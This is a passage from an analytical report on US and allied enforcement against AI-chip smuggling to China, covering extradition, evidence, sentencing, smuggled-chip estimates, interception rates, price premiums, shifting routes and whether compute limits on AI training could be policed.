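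American courts usually allow a trial even if agents tricked the defendant into travelling. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed the trial of a suspect even though agents had arranged to have him kidnapped in Mexico. Other governments may regard such a lure as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and some courts refuse to extradite a person whom foreign agents tricked into entering the country. The Justice Department therefore requires prosecutors to get approval from its international office before attempting a lure.

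A lure works best before the suspect learns of the charges. Steven Chang, the absent Super Micro defendant, would probably be suspicious of an invitation to travel abroad, such as one to a conference in Tokyo.

Some fugitives return without being lured. Frank Bazzarre, the former chairman of the Maryland company Technics, left a board meeting in 1983 while investigators searched his office, and fled to Europe. He returned in 1985 and pleaded guilty to export violations, the Los Angeles Times reported.

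### Treaties with seven places

The table gives the position as of the mid-2020s.

| Place | Extradition arrangement with the United States | Surrender of its own citizens | Effect on an AI-server case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | None | Chinese law forbids it | A suspect is safe while he stays there |
| Hong Kong | 1996 agreement, suspended in 2020 | Not available during the suspension | It no longer offers a working route to an American court |
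| Taiwan | None, but a legal assistance agreement since 2002 | Taiwanese law generally forbids it | Taiwan can share evidence and prosecute locally |
| Singapore | 1931 treaty with Britain, still in force for Singapore | Possible, as in the Corezing case | Fraud is a safer basis than a breach of US export rules |
| Malaysia | 1995 treaty | Possible, though Malaysia may prosecute instead | The 2025 permit rule may provide a matching offence |
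| Thailand | 1983 treaty | Thailand may refuse | An export charge may have no Thai equivalent |
| Japan | 1978 treaty | Japan may refuse | Japan's export law may provide a matching offence |

Chang is a Taiwanese citizen, so Taiwan is unlikely to surrender him even if its relations with Washington are excellent. A Malaysian broker faces greater legal risk in his own country, particularly if he lied to a supplier or moved servers after the permit rule took effect. The rule probably cannot support a case over an earlier shipment if the Malaysian court requires the conduct to have been a crime at the time.

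### Foreign records and witnesses

An American court generally cannot start a trial without the defendant. Once he is there, prosecutors have to prove what happened abroad. Federal law lets them use a foreign company's ordinary business records if someone responsible for the records certifies them in writing, so a Taiwanese bank clerk does not have to fly to New York to introduce account statements. But prosecutors first have to get the records. Taiwan can supply them under the 2002 agreement, while a 2018 Chinese law forbids people in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal authorities without official approval.

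Prosecutors do not always need to prove that each server reached China. Because the crime in a conspiracy charge is the agreement, messages planning an illegal shipment can be more important evidence than a photograph from a Chinese data centre.

Emails can also be hard to use against a defendant. In Lui's case, an alleged co-conspirator wrote to a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to China. A jury can normally consider a co-conspirator's statement against the defendant only if the person made it during the conspiracy and to further it. Telling an official where the servers went could look more like a confession than an attempt to further the conspiracy. Prosecutors have a better argument if they can show that the writer wanted the official's help. They could also use shipping records to prove that the servers went to China.

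Foreign witnesses are harder to obtain because an American court cannot order a foreigner abroad to appear. It can let lawyers question the witness abroad before trial, with that country's permission. The Bureau's *A U.S. Judge Clears an Accused Fentanyl Broker to Seek His Witness* reports that Judge Keith Ellison let the defendant in a Houston fentanyl case seek testimony from a witness in China, despite prosecutors' objections. The defence planned to send its request to China's Ministry of Justice. A defendant in an AI-server case could also ask to question a buyer in Shenzhen, which might delay the trial for months.

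### Proving that the defendant knew

A criminal export conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully. Under *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the defendant must generally have known that the conduct was unlawful, but need not have known the exact rule. Prosecutors can also use evidence that the defendant strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. A salesperson who carelessly failed to ask a good question may not have committed a crime.

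Messages can settle this question if they show the defendant discussing the law. According to Fortune (2026), records in a case against Zheng, Kelly and Tommy Shad English contain a message in which Zheng wanted references to China removed because they would draw the government's attention to an embargo violation. When Kelly said they had already shared those details, Zheng allegedly replied, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." If the messages are genuine, they suggest he knew the destination and the legal problem.

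In Los Angeles, agents seized phones from Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, whom prosecutors accused of exporting AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The Justice Department said the phones contained messages about sending chips through Malaysia to evade American law.

Changes in government policy can make a defendant's knowledge harder to prove. The Houston investigation that began with the mislabelled Nvidia goods led to charges against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Fox's complaint accused Yuan under the main export control statute. A separate complaint by Christopher O'Neill, another Commerce agent, accused Gong of conspiracy and smuggling. The Wire China reported that both men have pleaded not guilty. Hours after the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved customers in China the H200, one of the chips in the case.

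That announcement did not legalise shipments made earlier in 2025 without a licence. But a jury may find it odd that the government is prosecuting people for exporting a chip it now allows some Chinese customers to buy. Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that the rules had not yet changed when the chips were shipped, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

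### Disputes over evidence

In June 2026 the Houston judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished White House material on chip policy. He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department were both part of the branch of government prosecuting the defendants. Prosecutors said the material was privileged, and Bloomberg Tax reported that Hoyt had indicated he would dismiss the case if they did not produce it. He withdrew the demand on 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), and postponed the trial.

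Hoyt's order concerned what the defence could see, but a judge can also keep evidence from the jury by excluding it. EconoTimes's survey of five American chip cases mentions one decision excluding key evidence, but does not name the case or describe the evidence. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether prosecutors made an avoidable mistake or how much the ruling weakened their case.

Judges exclude evidence for several reasons, including an illegal search or an unreliable record of who held an item. Whether a search was illegal can depend on where it took place. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on searches did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, even though American agents had helped search them. A Malaysian broker would therefore have trouble using those limits to exclude servers found in his Kuala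 Lumpur warehouse. Geng and Yang could make a stronger challenge if agents had searched their phones in California without a valid warrant.

In July 2026, a New York judge in the Huawei case refused to exclude four laptops and two recordings involving employees, according to *Huawei Loses Bid To Block Laptop Evidence In NY RICO Case* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

### Sentences for AI-chip smuggling

The clearest public example of a sentence so far is short. On 12 June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China illegally, according to Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*. The extra day can shorten the time served. Federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off per year for good conduct, but only if their sentence is longer than a year:

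366 − 54 = 312 days, or about ten months.

EconoTimes refers to "judgments" in the five cases it surveyed but does not give their terms. Alan Hao Hsu, who pleaded guilty in the Houston investigation, was on bond awaiting sentencing when the Justice Department announced the charges against Yuan and Gong.

The California sentence is well below the 34 to 40 months in the Corezing case. It is also shorter than the three years Edward King, a California company president, received in the 1980s after shipping about $800,000 of disc-making equipment to Bulgaria, according to the Los Angeles Times. King's case involved far less money than most of the AI-server cases, but judges also consider a defendant's role, criminal record and cooperation.

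Federal sentencing guidelines may explain part of the difference. The guidelines, which are advisory, set a starting level of 26 for export offences that evade national security controls and 14 for most others. For someone with no criminal record, those levels correspond to 63 to 78 months and 15 to 21 months in prison, respectively. A guilty plea usually lowers the second range to 10 to 16 months, which would include the California sentence.

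BIS formally controls chips under entry 3A090 for "regional stability", which its regulations treat as a separate category from national security. A defence lawyer can therefore argue for the lower starting level at sentencing, while prosecutors can point to the government's repeated statements that the controls protect national security. The starting level does not depend on the number of chips, so this classification could affect a broker's sentence more than whether he shipped 50 servers or 500.

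## How much enforcement has stopped

The most direct measure of enforcement is the interception rate, the share of diverted goods that officers stop from reaching forbidden buyers. For AI chips, it appears to be very low. According to published accounts of American cases, agents had stopped about 860 chips by the end of 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then.

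Enforcement can also work without a seizure, by raising the price that Chinese buyers pay, delaying their deliveries, or frightening sellers and their staff away from the trade. Seizure figures don't include the diversions that compliance officers prevent by refusing suspicious orders.

Counts of seizures and arrests are a poor guide to any of this, because

goods seized = goods diverted × interception rate.

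If customs seizes 100 servers one year and 200 the next, it may have become twice as good at finding them, or smugglers may be sending twice as many. Arrests also depend on how many agents are looking. If enforcement scared every smuggler into giving up, seizures and arrests would both fall to zero.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled smuggling through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and through real cloud companies that pass on part of what they buy.

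The newest detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers 2024 and 2025. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on their speed with 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and blends the results.

The first method starts with cases that prosecutors or journalists have described, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for half of that. Another 111,000 comes from Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. In that case the evidence is a gap between the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form,

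smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of the alleged chips reached China and outsiders detected a quarter of all smuggling, the result is

282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000,

which is close to Epoch AI's own median of about 530,000 for this method. But Epoch AI thinks the detection rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. The same calculation gives 1.4 million at 10 percent and 176,000 at 80 percent. The central figure of 25 percent draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders.

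The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. It then adds an estimate for chips that buyers import without a dealer. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years.

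The blended estimate has a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the two methods adds limited confidence because both rely on a small number of news investigations and may count some of the same chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk separately estimated 452,000, but built that estimate on the CNAS model.

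SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives the highest figure. In November 2026 it said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The firm does not explain how it converts chips into power. Counting only the chips, at 700 watts for each H200, 1.5 gigawatts is about 2.1 million chips. Including the servers and cooling, as in the earlier estimate for Company-1, raises the power per chip to about 1.66 kilowatts and lowers the total to about 900,000.

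Another often-cited figure is 115,000, the number of restricted Nvidia processors that a group of data centres in western China could hold, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Engadget. This capacity shows demand for the chips, but not that they have arrived. However, Bloomberg's sources also said that American officials now believe China has smuggled in at least that many.

Customs statistics provide a check that does not depend on informants or indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100s at the price in the Lui case. Some of the gap may not come from smuggling, since two countries can value the same goods differently, and a server that travels through Hong Kong may appear in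 Malaysia's records as an export to Hong Kong.

Open records identify far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

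The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands by the end of 2025, since even half of the published allegations would add up to 141,000. It does not show whether the true figure is closer to 200,000 or a million.

### What officers have seized

The table lists the value of each main case next to the goods that officers are known to have stopped. It leaves out cases with no exact published value.

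| Case | Value alleged | Known to have been stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $510 million in servers diverted | None announced |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million in servers | None announced |
| Houston | $160 million in chips exported or attempted | At least 728 H200s and 85 other chips |
| Tampa | $3.89 million in payments | 50 H200s |
| Singapore | $390 million in server purchases | None announced |
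| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, about $72 million at the US price | 56 servers, with 448 chips |

Some of the reported figures overlap, so adding them would count the same goods twice. The $510 million in the Super Micro case is part of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent. The 917 servers in Singapore's newest charges came from Aperia, so they are probably already included in the $390 million. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of chips reached China between April and July 2025, and some of those may have been in the Super Micro servers.

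The sums also measure different things. Dennis adds up the four American cases to get about $974 million in diverted chips and servers, but the Tampa figure is money received and the Houston figure includes chips that were never exported. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that American authorities seized €148 million worth of chips in Texas, but that is the $160 million Houston total for the whole alleged scheme, converted into euros. The Justice Department put the hardware and cash seized in that investigation at more than $50 million.

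Even the value of a single seizure can vary, a problem that counting chips avoids. Clubic values about 50 of the Taiwanese servers at €13.9 million, or less than €280,000 each. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* values the 74 that reached China at roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each.

The American cases account for 863 stopped chips, all by the end of 2025. Treating each as one H100, the interception rate against Epoch AI's median is

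863 ÷ (863 + 660,000) ≈ 0.13 percent.

Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the rate is only 0.3 percent. Governments do not announce every seizure, but even if they had stopped ten times as many chips as the published cases show, the rate against the median estimate would be about 1.3 percent.

The share stopped is higher within the schemes that prosecutors know about. Excluding the Tampa payments, the alleged values in the table total about $1.4 billion, and the stopped hardware was worth roughly $67 million, or about 5 percent. Most of these investigations began after the servers were gone. They can still lead to convictions, but they recovered very little of the hardware.

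### The smuggler's sum

A smuggler can afford to lose some servers if the others sell for enough. Suppose each server costs *c*, sells in China for *p*, and has a probability *q* of being stopped. The expected profit per server is

(1 − *q*)*p* − *c*,

which reaches zero when

*q* = 1 − *c*/*p*.

Clubic gives prices of about €509,000 for a B300 server in the United States and €925,000 in China, which make the break-even rate

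1 − 509,000 ÷ 925,000 = 45 percent.

These prices seem to come from a Reuters report of 30 April 2026, in which Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) wrote that a B300 server cost about $550,000 in the United States and 7 million yuan, or about $1 million, in China. Both of Clubic's figures match those dollar prices when converted at the same exchange rate. Reuters relied on four anonymous people in the industry. The break-even rate is 46 percent if calculated from the report's yuan price instead of the rounded $1 million.

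Taiwan stopped 56 of the 130 servers in the Keelung case, or 43 percent, just below the break-even rate. At Clubic's prices, the scheme would still have made

74 × €925,000 − 130 × €509,000 ≈ €2.3 million,

before paying for transport, rented space and helpers. But the servers allegedly left Taiwan from January 2026 onwards, and the Chinese price had been only about 4 million yuan late in 2025, when the American price was about $500,000. At those prices the same scheme would have lost about $22 million. Prosecutors say Flying Tiger's head received more than $21.2 million from the resales, but that may be money he took in before paying for the servers.

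The 43 percent is also a poor guide to smuggling in general, since the case is known only because someone caught it. If there were ten schemes of 130 servers each, and customs discovered one and stopped 56 of its servers, the interception rate would be 43 percent for that scheme but about 4 percent overall (56 of 1,300). Within a detected scheme, the rate depends mostly on how early the detection came. Taiwanese customs demanded a permit at the sixth shipment, and might have stopped nearly everything if it had done so at the first.

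Punishment adds another cost. If a scheme with *n* servers has a probability *r* of ending in a penalty that costs the smuggler *L*, the expected profit per server becomes

(1 − *q*)*p* − *c* − *rL*/*n*.

An American seller of 130 servers at $550,000 each could face a civil penalty of twice the transaction value, or $143 million. A 10 percent chance of paying it adds $110,000 to the expected cost of each server and lowers the break-even interception rate from 46 to 36 percent. A broker who keeps his money abroad can ignore the fine. If he would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison and has a 10 percent chance of serving five, the risk of prison adds less than $4,000 per server and hardly changes the break-even rate.

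Punishment should deter employees much more, because they take a similar risk for much less money. One of the Super Micro managers charged in Taiwan earned a bonus of about $84,000 on the sales, and prosecutors are seeking five years in prison. With a 10 percent chance of that sentence, even someone who valued a year of freedom at only $200,000 would have an expected loss of $100,000, more than the bonus. A scheme often needs an employee to get a false order past the supplier's checks, so prosecuting a few such employees may reduce smuggling more than seizing the scheme's last shipment.

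### The price of a server in China

If enforcement makes chips harder to get, the gap between Chinese and American prices should widen. The table gives reported prices and the break-even interception rates they imply.

| Date and product | Price in China | Price in the United States | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one A100 chip | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 50% |
| July 2025, B200 server | $420,000–490,000 | About a third less | 33% |
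| Late 2025, B300 server | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 15% |
| April 2026, B300 server | 7 million yuan ($1.02 million) | $550,000 | 46% |
| June 2026, B300 server | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 50–64% |
| Late November 2026, B300 server | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–1.2 million | 60–85% |

The first price comes from Reuters reporters who visited Shenzhen's electronics market, as quoted by TechPowerUp. The *Financial Times* collected the second, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* describes it as a premium of about 50 percent. The next two come from Reuters. The June price in China comes from the *Financial Times*, as cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, which gives an American price of around $400,000. The upper American figure for June is Reuters' price from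 April.

*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a late-November markup of five to six times the American price, based on quotes The Washington Post got in Shenzhen. The South China Morning Post found a similar Chinese price, 22 million yuan, but higher American prices of $770,000 to $1.2 million, according to *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). The premium is large in both reports, but its size depends heavily on the American price used.

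The early part of the series suggests that enforcement was weak. The Chinese premium fell from about 100 percent in 2023 to 17 percent late in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. If buyers were getting more hardware at a smaller markup, the smugglers' supply was probably growing faster than demand. The products differ, so the comparison is rough.

Prices rose sharply in 2026, and Reuters' sources attributed much of the rise to enforcement. They said supply had dried up after American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, in March. They also said many Chinese technology companies avoided holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they feared American sanctions. If they are right, the indictment deterred both sellers and buyers, although it recovered no servers.

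By late November, the quantity on sale appeared to have fallen too. A Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had long been out of stock to buy or rent, and that the H200, H100 and A100 were the best he could offer. Others said deliveries took several weeks or longer. The rent for a B300 had risen nearly 10 percent in China since mid-November but had fallen about 7 percent in the United States since October, which suggests that the shortage was not worldwide.

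But demand was rising at the same time. The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba for its Qwen models, each reported that use had grown roughly six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and February or March 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Reuters. B300 servers also became more expensive in the United States. If the higher listings are right, the American price rose 1.5 to 2.4 times in about a year, compared with 5.5 times in China, so higher costs everywhere explain part of the Chinese increase but not most of it.

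The November 2026 rule makes the latest prices especially hard to interpret. Its licence requirement should reduce the supply of smuggled servers, but its limits on renting computing power abroad may have led some Chinese companies to look for smuggled ones instead. Both effects raise the price, but the second does so by making smuggling more attractive.

Licensed sales could lower black-market prices. After the US government said in July 2025 that it would again allow sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, black-market activity fell. The United States has since approved large sales of the H200, but Reuters reported in April 2026 that none had shipped because the US and Chinese governments disagreed over the conditions. Doubt about those deliveries helped to raise the price of the B300. If H200s start arriving in large numbers, the black-market premium may fall even if customs enforcement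 becomes much better.

Chinese chips could have the same effect. Beijing has urged companies to buy from domestic suppliers, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle Nvidia hardware, but some buyers pay $3 million for a server, which suggests they still see a need.

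A high premium limits what Chinese companies can do. At $3 million per server, a company gets between a sixth and two-fifths of the hardware that an American competitor gets for the same money. But a smuggler who buys servers for $600,000 and sells them for $3 million can lose four out of five and still break even. As prices rise, seizures deter less, and new people have more reason to enter the trade. However, The Insider's *WP* reports that, according to one Shenzhen trader, demand becomes very low beyond a certain price, which is bad for his business.

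Smugglers may also find hardware easier to buy. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale after the rule came out (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Data centres in Southeast Asia that had rented to Chinese customers no longer needed all their hardware. Second-hand servers are riskier for enforcement than new ones because the original supplier's checks ended at delivery.

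### Whether the routes have moved

According to Clubic, American prosecutors had mostly described routes through Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore before the Keelung case. The Taiwanese defendants allegedly sent servers through Indonesia and then turned to Japan. Singapore had made its first arrests in February 2025 and Malaysia had introduced its permit rule that July, so by early 2026 smugglers had reasons to avoid both countries.

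The route through Japan looks like displacement, in which enforcement in one place moves a crime to another, but only eight servers are known to have gone that way, all in one scheme. The shipments that C4ADS found in Vietnam and India date from 2023 to 2025, so smugglers were already using several routes before the recent prosecutions. Investigators also tend to find routes where they look, so the Japanese route, which came to light in 2026, may be older than that.

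Enforcement still achieves something when it pushes smugglers onto a new route, which takes time to set up, usually costs more, and may bring the goods past another customs service. But smugglers may move to a country whose officers have never seen an AI server. Ten days after the November rule, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, so the next shift in routes could be large.

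Trade statistics could show where smuggling moves. If smuggling through Malaysia falls, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records should shrink. If it moves to Japan or India, a gap should open between Chinese records and theirs. A shrinking gap in Malaysia with no new one elsewhere would be much better evidence of success than a count of arrests, although servers that smugglers also hide from Chinese customs would not appear in either country's records.

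### What Operation Exodus achieved

Supporters of Operation Exodus, the US Customs programme of the 1980s, faced the same measurement problem. By April 1985 the programme had seized goods worth about nine times its $28 million in start-up funding, but nobody knew the value of the goods that got through.

William von Raab, who ran the Customs Service, pointed to the smugglers' difficulties, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets had once carried off technology "by the truckload" but were now "using shopping bags". Soviet-bloc buyers routinely paid three times the market price and accepted uncertain deliveries. Von Raab was defending his own programme, but the prices support his claim. They also show why the trade continued, since a smuggler who charges three times cost can lose 67 percent of shipments and still break even.

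The case of Edward King, the California company president who supplied disc-making equipment to Bulgaria, shows how large those margins were. Bulgaria agreed to pay nearly $7 million for equipment worth $2 million. King had shipped about $800,000 worth when customs agents seized the remaining 60 percent. If Bulgaria had paid only for the share it received, it would have paid about $2.8 million, still more than all the equipment had cost. The deal was a bad one for King because he was sentenced to three years in prison.

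The Soviet Union's losses are harder to estimate. Stephen Bryen, a Defense Department official, said that the technology gap had narrowed during the 1970s and was widening again because of tighter controls. American companies were also innovating quickly, which would have widened the gap anyway. Secret Soviet documents obtained by French intelligence show that smuggled Western technology saved aircraft makers about $65 million in 1979. That was before Exodus, and the newspaper gives no later figure for comparison.

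The costs at home were easier to see. Semiconductor companies complained that delays to lawful exports made them look like unreliable suppliers. A 1987 National Academies study, *Balancing the National Interest*, estimated the short-run cost of the controls at about $9.3 billion for 1985, along with about 188,000 lost jobs. Those estimates cover all licensing and lost sales under American and CoCom controls, and catching smugglers was a small part of that system. They still suggest that the value of seized goods is too small to justify such a system, so the justification has to be what the Soviets could have done with the technology.

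### BIS's budget and the trade it polices

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS reported in June 2025, and the White House had requested $313 million for the next fiscal year, a 64 percent increase. CNAS compares the part of the budget that pays for export enforcement, about $55 million a year, with the roughly $140 million that smugglers probably earned in just three reported cases.

The United States exports about $2 trillion of goods a year, so BIS's whole budget is about one cent for every $100 of exports. Few of those goods are sensitive, but BIS is also responsible for reexports between foreign countries, which American export figures don't include. Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS. BIS's annual enforcement budget would buy about 18 B300 servers at late-November prices in Shenzhen.

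More enforcement funding would probably be worthwhile even if it stopped only a few more chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If doubling the $55 million raised the interception rate by one percentage point, officers would stop about 4,800 more of these, worth around $170 million at the price in the Lui case. CNAS argues that extra enforcement could also pay for itself, since several of the known cases could each have led to a penalty of over $200 million. However, BIS could realistically collect such sums only from companies with American assets.

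BIS also has no agreed way to tell whether the spending is effective. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule gives no country-specific evidence for the five countries and does not specify how BIS will measure success.

Random checks would give a better answer than seizures or prices. If BIS had a register of exported chips, it could pick 1,000 at random and ask the owners to prove where the chips are. If owners could not account for 50 of them, about 5 percent of all registered chips would be unaccounted for, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Officers would have to follow up each of the 50, because some would be broken or mislaid rather than smuggled. The sample would include chips diverted through schemes that nobody had detected, and repeating it every year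 would show whether diversion was rising or falling.

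## Whether customs and courts could police limits on AI training hardware

BIS could use random checks to estimate how many exported chips are missing, but how much a missing chip matters depends on what the controls are for. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China so that Chinese AI companies have less computing power than their American competitors. Some researchers instead propose an agreed limit on AI training that would bind many countries, including the United States and China.

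The present controls restrict which companies may have a chip. Some leakage is tolerable, because a few thousand smuggled chips add little to a country that already has millions. An agreed limit on training would instead forbid certain training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. A lawful owner could carry out a forbidden run on chips in a registered building. A customs officer can't tell from a server what somebody will compute on it, so customs could help mainly by keeping chips out of buildings that nobody inspects.

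### How training hardware differs from other contraband

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through its hardware. It argues that large clusters of chips are hard to hide, governments can withhold chips, computing power is easy to count, and very few companies make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading chips, three companies supply almost all the fast memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Unlike heroin or rifles, most chips could be counted as they are made by inspectors at a few factories.

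The equipment is also bulky, but weight doesn't hinder a smuggler who sends a server as ordinary air freight with plausible papers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia once pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes and doesn't fit in a backpack, according to Head Topics. His critics replied that smugglers use third countries and intermediary companies, not backpacks. The equipment can also be taken apart. The Houston shipment included boards of eight chips each, and a single H100 card weighs little more than a kilogram.

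Power use is harder to disguise. By the estimate used earlier for Company-1, 100,000 H100s need about 166 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Epoch AI finds sites of that size using satellite images, permits and public documents, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*.

The size of the lawful trade helps smugglers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that more than 60 of the largest sites together have computing power equal to 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of what is deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million. The total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the world added about 31 million H100-equivalents in the past year, or 85,000 a day. Epoch AI's median estimate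 for smuggling into China over two years is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which equals about eight days of that growth.

Honest companies also buy in small lots and resell used servers, so neither is suspicious in itself.

### How many missed shipments matter

The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, according to Kiplinger. The 863 chips that agents stopped in the published American cases would make up less than 0.1 percent of it. A single training run may use only part of such a site, so a better comparison starts from the number of operations in a run:

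chips needed = operations in the run ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds).

Training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, so one chip does roughly 3.1 × 10²¹ useful operations in 90 days. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for two well-known models because their makers have not published the figures. The bottom row shows the limit in a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants to halt development of AI far more capable than people.

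| Training run | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Power with cooling | Loads like the 74 servers that left Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 270 MW | About 110 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,500 | 11 MW | 4 or 5 |
| Limit in MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | 325 | 0.5 MW | About a fifth of one |

The last column counts each of the 592 B300 chips in those servers as 2.5 H100s.

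Officers could miss dozens of loads like the one from Taiwan and still keep a Chinese company from repeating the Grok 4 run with smuggled chips, provided that they eventually stopped the flow. They haven't stopped it, and by Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled for four such runs at once if one company held them all, though in practice they are divided among many buyers.

If customs missed a single shipment, its recipient could break MIRI's limit. Whoever received the Taiwanese servers could do four forbidden training runs at once in an ordinary commercial building with a good power supply. No customs service stops every smuggled shipment, so enforcing a limit that low would need inspectors who can find chips after they arrive.

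### Computing power rented across borders

Chinese companies can also train models without importing anything. A company in Beijing can send its data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result.

Renting of this kind accounts for about a fifth of China's computing power, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. For computing power suitable for the most advanced models, ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. It calls these figures illustrative. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the tracked capacity. Kiplinger ranks one of them, DayOne's Nusajaya, as the fifth-largest AI data centre in the world.

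According to WilmerHale, BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The release of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

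The November 2026 rule restricts renting by controlling the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the site supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758,

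so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is only 223 of the newer B300s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

With 758 H100s, a company would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training run but only about 39 days to reach MIRI's limit. The BIS threshold therefore allows research and small models but makes frontier training at one site impractical. BIS adds together data centres that share work "as a unified whole", including over digital links. A company might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators for separate projects that don't need to share a cluster.

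### Who checks the customers

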